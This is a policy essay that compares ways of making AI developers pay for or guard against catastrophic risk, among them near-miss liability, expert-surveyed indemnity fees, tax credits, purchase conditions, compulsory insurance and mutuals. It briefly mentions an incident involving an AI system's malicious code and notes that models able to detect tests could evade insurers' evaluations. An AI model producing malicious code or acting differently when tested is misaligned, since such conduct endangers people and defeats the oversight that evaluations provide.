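The damages could depend heavily on which expert the court believes. Suppose one expert testifies that the system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure that US regulators use, gives damages of $80 billion. If another expert puts the chance at one in ten million, the damages fall to $8 billion. The court could not check either estimate against past frequencies, because human extinction has never happened.

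In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil replies that juries need not be accurate in every case if they are not biased on average. This is true for a developer that can pay any award. But suppose juries award $6 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the others. The average award is $600 million, but a company with $1 billion of assets expects to lose only $100 million. Juries must also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If they award $400 million against both, precautions do not reduce the award.

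Weil also argues that regulators face a harder task, because they must know both how large a risk is and what developers should do about it. This is a good argument for liability where nobody yet knows which precautions work. It is weaker for familiar precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters, which an inspector can check without estimating the chance of extinction.

### Near misses that never reach court

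Under Weil's scheme, a developer pays only if somebody sues. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of lawsuits like the two above, whether or not the developer takes precautions. For a careless developer to pay $600 million a year on average, the awards must total $6 billion when the lawsuits occur. The formula produces this result if CT is the compensation expected beforehand, which is $0.4 million. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm that the system has actually done. The awards would then total only $600 million, and the developer would expect to pay $60 million a year without precautions and $20 million with them, a saving too small to justify spending $100 million on precautions. If CT is estimated this way, the annual chance of lawsuits would have to be at least 25% for the precautions to be worth their cost.

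On AXRP, Weil accepts that his proposal requires each dangerous system to be highly likely to produce a near miss before it produces a catastrophe. Lawsuits need not be common, because expecting to pay could make developers careful enough to avoid them. Weil also concedes that some kinds of catastrophe may happen without warning, and wants other policies to deal with those.

An incident that serves as a serious warning can also cause no harm that a court could compensate. Mythos 5's malicious code, for example, hurt nobody, so CP and the punitive damages would both be zero. A contract can cover this gap by reducing the fee after a near miss, as the US Energy Department does.

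American law would have to change before courts could use the formula. Courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be acceptable, whereas the trial patients' award above is 375 times their compensation. In almost every state, damages for a death also exclude the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule means that a developer would owe nothing for a quick and painless extinction. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the necessary changes to punitive damages, but says on AXRP that legislatures almost never pass laws that make suing easier.

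### An indemnity fee set by surveyed experts

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that damages of this kind would make developers more careful, because the signal would be unclear and a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Trout proposes that the government take over developers' liability for the largest disasters and charge them a fee based on the risk. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay the fee for each training run.

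A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. It would estimate the probability of each by surveying independent experts and the developers, perhaps once a year. Developers know things about their systems that the government does not, and a survey lets them reveal what this knowledge implies about the risk without disclosing their secrets.

Since nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which expert was right, Trout would reward answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an opinion and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The score for the opinion is

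ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a developer's annual risk of catastrophe is closer to 0.1% or 0.3%.

| Answer | Experts who give it | Average prediction | Score |
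|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 80 | −0.13 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 20 | +0.41 |

At $10,000 a point, each expert in the minority earns about $4,100, and each expert in the majority loses about $1,300. The minority would have lost money if only ten experts had agreed with it, so the method does not simply reward unusual opinions. An expert who has seen signs of poor security will suspect that others have seen them too, and that those who have not will underestimate how many people are worried. The expert's honest opinion is therefore the one most likely to be more common than predicted. Prelec showed that honesty pays best if respondents expect most of the others to be honest.

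The agency would still have to turn the answers into a fee. Averaging them gives a risk of 0.16% and a fee of $320 million, while using only the highest-scoring answer gives a fee of $600 million.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

A developer has a reason to understate its own risk. If it is one of the 100 experts and the agency averages their answers, changing its answer from 0.3% to 0.1% saves it $4 million, far more than it could lose on the survey at $10,000 a point. Trout suggests either greatly raising the survey payments or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Ignoring the answer is cheaper, but the developer could still exaggerate its rivals' risks. Trout hopes this rivalry will stop developers from agreeing to understate one another's risks, and also proposes fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a panel on which a large majority of the experts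 are independent.

Experts can also influence one another without conspiring. The scoring rule works best when they predict others' answers from private information, so Trout would forbid participants from running their own survey just before the official one. But AI experts regularly publish their views on catastrophic risk and read one another's. If they already know what most of their colleagues will say, few answers will be surprisingly common.

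Honest experts can also all be wrong. If they believe both risks are a tenth of their true size, the developer's fee is $60 million without precautions and $20 million with them, so taking precautions saves $40 million, which is less than they cost. If the experts overestimate both risks tenfold, the fees are $6 billion and $2 billion, which might lead the developer to abandon a useful system. The scoring rule can't detect either mistake, because it compares the experts' estimates with one another and not with events. The agency could include some questions that events will settle within a year, such as how many serious incidents a developer will report, but experts who answer these well may not be good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

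Trout recommends basing the fee on a training run's computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. A typical survey question would be how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended on nothing else, two developers training equally large models would pay the same however careful they were. The indemnity could then even make developers less careful, because the government would have taken over their liability without rewarding their precautions. To avoid this, the surveyed experts would have to assess each developer separately, using evidence from inspections. Trout criticizes the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for a similar fault, since they depended only on a plant's maximum power.

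Weil and Trout disagree mainly about when anyone can estimate the risk. On AXRP, Weil says a tax might work if officials could assess a system perfectly at release, but he expects a near miss to reveal much more. The advantage of estimating the risk early is that every developer pays, including those whose systems never cause a lawsuit. Both are among the many contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which recommends special institutions for the most extreme AI risks, possibly including government support.

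Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Each developer gives money to the projects it finds useful, and the government tops up each project so that

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each give a project $1 million, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gives $4 million and nobody else contributes, the government adds nothing. The scheme favours research that helps several developers, which each might otherwise leave to the others to fund. But it gives a developer a reason to pose as several contributors, since one that split its $4 million equally among four front companies would obtain the full $12 million subsidy.

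### Tax credits, certified products and medals

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewarding precautions instead of charging for risk, partly because American politicians are reluctant to impose new burdens on AI companies. The rewards include tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems, preferential treatment in government purchasing, and a presidential medal for about three organisations a year.

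A tax credit lowers B, the cost of precautions. In the running example, a 25% credit would reduce B from $100 million to $75 million, and the smallest sufficient stake from $50 billion to $37.5 billion. That would change the decision only of a developer with between $37.5 billion and $50 billion to lose. Developers with more to lose would already take the precautions, and the credit would be too small to persuade those with less. This calculation treats precautions as all or nothing, whereas Arbel expects the credit to influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers. It may well do so, since tax credits for rare-disease research seem to have influenced drug companies in a similar way.

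The more serious difficulty is again deciding what counts as safety research. Arbel argues that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so they would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company that already planned $1 billion of safety work could collect $250 million in subsidies without taking any new precautions.

Credits for customers would give developers a much stronger incentive. If all the customers of a developer with $47 billion of annual revenue received a 10% credit, a rate Arbel mentions as possible, the developer would have a price advantage worth up to $4.7 billion a year. Even if skipping precautions carried only a 20% chance of losing certification, the expected loss would easily exceed the cost of the precautions. But the government would give up $4.7 billion in taxes to avoid $400 million of expected harm. Like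 the annual bonus considered earlier, the credit is partly a transfer, but it would be a poor use of public money unless certification also prevented many other harms.

Medals cost very little. Arbel cites the Baldrige Award, an American award for well-run companies that carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by a government agency estimated its benefits at 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Firms choose whether to apply for the award or the programme, so well-run and safe firms may be more likely to apply. Injury rates also reassured BP before its refinery exploded. A medal might help a developer recruit safety researchers, but a public leaderboard based on test results would encourage developers to train their models for the tests.

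### Safety reviews as a condition of purchase

In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the White House to bar large AI developers from federal contracts unless their models pass a safety review before release. Large developers would be those that spend at least $100 million a year on training frontier models or earn at least $500 million from AI. The review would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Officials could not take part in reviewing a company if their agency was in a legal or contract dispute with it, which is a sensible rule after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

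The value of this condition depends on how much business a developer could lose. The table assumes that failing the review costs a developer a year of the affected sales, that half of that revenue is profit, and that the review has a 20% chance of catching missing precautions. The developer's total revenue is $47 billion.

| Sales at risk | Share of revenue | Profit lost after failing | Expected loss from skipping precautions |
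|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, as in a two-year, $200 million contract | 0.2% | $50 million | $10 million |
| $940 million | 2% | $470 million | $94 million |
| $4.7 billion | 10% | $2.35 billion | $470 million |

The precautions cost $100 million, so the review alone would be enough only if it put slightly more than 2% of revenue at risk. A developer with no federal sales would not need to take the review.

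Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains why federal purchasing can matter more than its share of sales suggests. Many contractors build AI models into the products they sell to agencies and may have to pass the government's conditions on to their suppliers, so a developer could face these conditions without signing a federal contract. Other customers may also copy the requirements. When a federal rule required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, many vendors made their ordinary products accessible because that was cheaper than maintaining separate versions. If a safety review spread in the same way, it could put 10% of revenue at risk instead of 0.2%.

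Tillipman adds that an agency can introduce a requirement gradually, first giving a higher score to bidders that have taken part in a review and later refusing bids from those that have not. The government's security checks for cloud computing began as guidance and became a practical necessity for selling to agencies, and Congress later wrote them into law.

The threat is less convincing when the government needs the product. About two months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models despite the label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Agencies would probably want similar exceptions if the best available model failed a safety review.

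The review also has to work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a proposal that OpenAI published in June for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. Khan finds that the proposal, including its conditions on government purchasing, relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The office could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A purchase condition can avoid the problem of missed deadlines, because an agency can wait for the result before buying, but this does not stop the developer from selling to everyone else.

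### What each scheme requires

| Scheme | What someone must estimate | Who pays | Does the charge or reward change with precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | The catastrophic risk at release, and how closely the injury is related to it | The developer, if someone sues | Yes, if the jury can judge the precautions |
| Indemnity fee | The probability and harm of each disaster | Every large developer, in advance | Only if experts assess each developer separately |
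| Tax credits and medals | Which work or products improve safety | Mostly taxpayers | Yes, for work that counts as safety |
| Purchase condition | Whether the developer meets a minimum standard | The developer, through the cost of compliance and lost sales | Only near the pass mark |

An agency can adopt a purchase condition without a court ruling or a new tax, but a pass-fail condition gives a developer no reason to exceed the minimum. A graded rating would give developers a reason if customers paid safer ones more. If only one customer, spending $100 million a year, used the rating, the price would have to vary by the full value of the contract to cover the cost of the example's precautions, even if the rating were perfectly accurate. If 50 such customers used it, a 2% price difference would be enough.

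## Insurers as monitors of AI developers

Customers can pay more for a safer developer only if someone can tell which developers are safer. An insurer has a financial reason to find out, because it pays the claims when it judges wrongly. It also collects premiums every year, so it can reward precautions even if no catastrophe ever happens.

In the running example, which uses illustrative figures, an insurer that covered all the harm would break even by charging each developer a premium equal to its average harm, much like the government indemnity fee. Precautions would again cut the developer's bill by four times what they cost. Unlike the government, an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money.

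Shavell's warning about compulsory insurance applies if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges them all the same. Without insurance, a developer with 60 billion dollars of its own at risk would spend 100 million a year on the precautions, because they would reduce its expected annual loss by 120 million. With full cover at a flat price, it can skip the precautions, keep the 100 million and leave the insurer to pay for any catastrophe.

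A developer with few assets has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the cover would pay for harm that the developer could never have afforded to pay for anyway. Proposals to use insurers as monitors therefore usually make the insurance compulsory.

### When insurers have reduced losses

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.

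Insurers can fund safety research, inspect their clients, charge risky ones more or refuse to cover them. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one US study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer still.

These methods work best with a few large clients. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. Specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. Having few competitors also helps, because a rival can poach a client that the first insurer has paid to make safer.

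Trout finds that pollution insurance has sometimes made firms less careful about small, frequent releases but has reduced catastrophic ones. This would be encouraging for AI, but part of the evidence comes from the Michigan fuel tanks described earlier, whose leaks were far too common to count as rare catastrophes.

An insurer can also cut its claims by helping a client escape blame. Some cyber insurers have given their clients lawyers who buried damaging information. Strict liability reduces the benefit of hiding a client's mistakes. Insurers also struggle with deliberate crime and with harm that takes decades to surface, such as harm from asbestos. The theft of a model's parameters could involve both.

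Trout expected a lack of assets to be the AI industry's main problem, but came to think that the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter more. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. A premium deals with overconfidence more directly than a large potential penalty, because managers who think a catastrophe will never happen still have to pay this year's bill. The experiments on rare losses also support using small, regular charges.

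### Insurers' record with earlier catastrophes

Trout examines how well insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe and concludes that they do reasonably well with dangers they have identified, even when data are scarce, but very badly with dangers they have not thought of.

Terrorism is the clearest example of insurers failing to price a rare catastrophe. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before.

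Life insurers had planned for epidemics before the Covid-19 pandemic and coped with it fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Trout points out that cyber insurance claims in 2017 came to only 32% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. The low ratio is weaker evidence of good pricing than it seems, because some of the NotPetya losses fell on ordinary policies whose insurers had not considered cyberattacks, and those losses would not appear in the cyber figures. Cyber insurers have also protected themselves with low limits and many exclusions.

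The nuclear case is more impressive. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied a one-in-400 chance of serious damage to a reactor's core in each year of operation. A government-commissioned report had put the chance at one in 20,000, and a 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers generally charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so they may have believed the risk was lower than their premiums implied.

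Insurers can price risk accurately without making anyone safer, since they can make a steady profit by charging every client enough to cover the average loss. The nuclear insurers also adjust each plant's premium after inspecting it, and their ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. This suggests they can recognize a badly run plant, but they may be seeing much the same things as the regulator.

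### A large mandate for a few developers

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Risks covered | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
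| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers cannot exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would offer small policies, wait for claims and then adjust their prices. The largest AI companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would check their precautions. The narrow mandate would force an insurer to study the risk beforehand, because it could not afford the loss if it waited to learn from its first claim.

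Insurers might refuse to offer the larger policies. They told Trout that they would charge about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make insurers set up a more expensive joint pool if the developers did not.

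The narrow mandate is the better design, but 2 billion dollars of cover is still small compared with the harm in the running example. Precautions would cut the expected payout on such a policy by only 4 million dollars a year, so an insurer could not justify a 100-million-dollar discount for taking them. The insurer's power to refuse cover is more useful. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, the insurer could demand the precautions, whatever they cost. But it would have little financial reason to do so, and a mutual would have even less, because its own members would be paying 100 million dollars to save 4 million in claims. The law would therefore have to specify some minimum precautions or require much more cover.

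Trout answers several objections to the mandate. One, from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, is that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk separately, as they have with cybersecurity. Trout accepts that this is hard but replies that insurers can require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers require clients to use more than a password to log in. Trout adds that insurers could base premiums on the size of a company's operations, which would discourage companies from deploying models too widely. But such premiums, like an indemnity fee based only on computing power, would not reward precautions.

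Insurers might also lobby to weaken liability law, though Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. Critics fear that relying on private inspectors would leave the government without its own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but notes that insurers' safety standards have sometimes become the basis for public ones. Officials would still need enough expertise to judge whether the insurer was doing its job.

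### The nuclear model

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they could not get insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying its main features for AI:

- The developer is strictly liable.
- The developer alone is liable, so victims do not have to work out which of several companies to sue, and insurers can concentrate their cover on one client.
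- The law caps the amount the developer must pay.
- The developer must carry insurance.

Payment for a nuclear accident comes in layers. Trout and colleagues put the first at about 500 million dollars, which commercial insurers cover. The second, worth about 13 billion, comes from the whole industry. Every operator must contribute to it, but only after an accident at any plant uses up the first layer. The government is responsible for dealing with anything beyond that.

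American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. After executives at one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI inspector with that much influence would be far more useful than one that could only adjust a premium.

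Critics have long argued that the cap on liability is a subsidy. With the same $13.5 billion limit in the running example, a careful developer would cause an average of $200 million of harm a year but pay for only $13.5 million of it. The public would bear the other $186.5 million without compensation. Precautions would save the developer and its insurers only $27 million a year, about a quarter of what the precautions cost.

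Trout replies that a company's assets already limit its liability, and that a cap keeps insurance affordable. This is a good reply for a small company, but a $13.5 billion cap would protect a great deal of Anthropic's or OpenAI's money. Trout seems to intend a far higher cap for AI, since the paper suggests that raising the cap well above $200 billion would mainly reduce how much developers do, not make them more careful. If competition is already pushing developers to deploy too much, as Trout argues in the 2025 article, that reduction would be an advantage.

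Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has so far earned the government a modest profit. But the government could have charged far too little for the risk and still made money, because it covers the layer least likely to be needed.

Sharing the second layer gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but it also reduces what an operator loses through its own carelessness. If five AI developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, the one responsible for a catastrophe would pay only $2.6 billion. The pool could charge that developer more afterwards if it was still in business.

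### What AI insurance covered in 2026

The AI insurance on sale in 2026 was far smaller than any of these proposals. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they advertised cover in 53% of cases, excluded the risk in 20% and left it unclear in the rest. These figures come mostly from public marketing, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay.

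The products cover everyday business risks, such as invented answers, copyright claims and models that become less accurate over time. Armilla offers one of the larger policies, with a limit of $25 million, and Trout's employer offers another, with a limit of $50 million. Meanwhile, other insurers are withdrawing coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, and W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for several of its policies.

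Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, say that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers don't charge for a risk they haven't noticed, so these policies give AI developers no reason to be careful. The policies are also unlikely to pay for the worst cases. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

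Insurance products don't seem to match recorded incidents closely either. Leung and colleagues report that seven products covered a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, although a database of 3,054 public incidents contained no examples of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. The mismatch suggests that insurers are covering the risks they know how to price, though gradual declines may be missing from the database because they don't make the news.

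The hardest problem for insurers is that many of their clients use the same few models. Three companies supply more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could lead to thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered an insurer's combined losses from such an event.

### Catastrophe bonds and a developers' mutual

Insurers often pass some of their hurricane risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put their money in a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified event occurs, the insurer takes the money to pay claims.

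A hurricane bond can use a measurement such as wind speed as its trigger. Leung and colleagues explain that AI has no accepted equivalent. A contract could specify an outage, the withdrawal of a model or a set amount of total claims, but the first two may have little to do with the harm. A model could be offline for a day without hurting anyone, or it could help somebody build a weapon while the service ran normally. Total claims would match the harm better, but courts might take years to settle them.

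Bonds are also an expensive way to cover very large losses, because the trust must hold the full amount from the start. They make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors would still need someone to assess the developer's precautions, so a bond could supplement an insurer but not replace its inspectors.

Trout and colleagues consider a mutual insurer more promising. The leading developers would own it and insure one another, and could use it to agree on good practice and fund safety research. It would return any surplus to its members. Developers could lend it engineers, since most of the relevant expertise is inside their companies. Ordinary insurers would contribute but could not supply most of the money.

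Protecting their own value from a catastrophe at another company gives developers a better reason to join a mutual insurer than saving on claims does. Suppose a catastrophe at one company would cut the value of a rival worth $1.4 trillion by 10%. Precautions that lowered the chance of this by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $280 million a year to the rival, nearly three times their cost. A mutual would give the rival a way to insist on these precautions. The incentive disappears if the rival expects to gain the failed company's customers.

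An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry has reactors, so each would have to pay a large share of any loss. A catastrophe might also destroy investors' confidence in all of them just as the payments fell due. The mutual should therefore collect much of its money in advance. Competitors would be reluctant to show one another their security arrangements, so the mutual would need inspectors who kept each member's secrets from the others.

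### Contracts that AI users could game

Insurers also need to stop clients from manipulating the terms. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, studies policies for businesses that use AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. The insurer charges for each risky action, and the paper identifies five ways a business could avoid these charges:

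- splitting a large action into small ones;
- choosing the harmless alternative used for comparison after seeing the charge;
- spreading actions across several accounts or related companies;
- using an unreliable model whose commands fail before the insurer's software can assess them;
- insuring one model and running another.

Unreliable commands are the least obvious of these. If the insurer treats a failed command as a safe outcome, the business gains from failure whenever

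charge avoided > value of the action + cost of the failure

Suppose the charge for an action is 3 dollars, the action is worth 1 dollar to the business, and a failed command costs the business 1 dollar. The business loses 2 dollars if the command works and 1 dollar if it fails, so a fee of 1 dollar per failure would remove the gain from failing. An insurer that did not know the business's costs could set the fee equal to the charge. In Chen's tests, one model produced invalid commands about 36% of the time, so an insurer that counted failures as safe would have rewarded businesses for choosing that model.

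Chen proves that suitable clauses can remove the gain from all five tricks, assuming, for example, that the insurer can identify companies under common control. But Chen notes that the clauses do not make the agent itself safe. They apply to businesses that use AI, and would not reveal whether a developer had neglected security or pre-release testing. A frontier developer's insurer could still borrow the rules on related companies and substituted models, since a developer might move a risky system into a subsidiary or replace the model the insurer had assessed.

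### What an insurer could see and pay

An insurer that covered all the leading developers could see more than an agency, which sees only the developer it buys from. The insurer could compare developers' precautions, employ permanent inspectors and hold in confidence commercial secrets that a developer would not show a customer. A developer could not avoid the insurer's oversight by selling to a different customer.

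Monitoring by insurers would not solve the technical problems of judging AI systems. Models that can detect a test would detect an insurer's test too. An insurer that depended on a handful of clients might also be lenient to keep them, unless the law gave it a monopoly. Insurers would probably be most effective with precautions that their engineers could check on site, such as access controls and monitoring records.

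The amount an insurer stands to lose determines how much effort it will put into monitoring. The table compares several levels of cover for the 200-billion-dollar catastrophe. The last column shows how much the precautions would reduce expected claims each year, which is also the largest discount an insurer could offer for taking them without losing money.

| Cover | Share of the harm | Yearly reduction in expected claims |
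|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a large AI policy in 2026) | 0.025% | $0.1 million |
| $2 billion (the proposed narrow mandate) | 1% | $4 million |
| $13.5 billion (the first two nuclear layers) | 7% | $27 million |
| $20 billion (the most that commercial insurers could offer one company) | 10% | $40 million |
| $50 billion (the approximate limit of private insurance) | 25% | $100 million |

The 20-billion-dollar figure is Trout's estimate, based on the largest policies that airlines and nuclear operators buy. Trout and colleagues consider losses above 50 billion dollars nearly uninsurable without government help. Fifty billion dollars also happens to be the smallest stake that would justify the precautions in the example.

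Insurance can still strengthen the incentive below that level. A developer with 20 billion dollars of cover, at a price that accurately reflected its precautions, would save 40 million dollars a year on premiums by taking them. It would then need only 30 billion of its own money at risk to justify the remaining 60 million of their annual cost. If the premium were the same with or without the precautions, the cover would add no incentive, and the developer would again need 50 billion of its own money at risk.

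Even with the largest commercial cover, $180 billion of harm would fall on the developer, its victims and the government. The government could set conditions, such as security requirements and the right to inspect, in return for covering the losses that nobody else can. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. No private inspector could produce that evidence, and an insurer could use it to refuse cover before a model is released.
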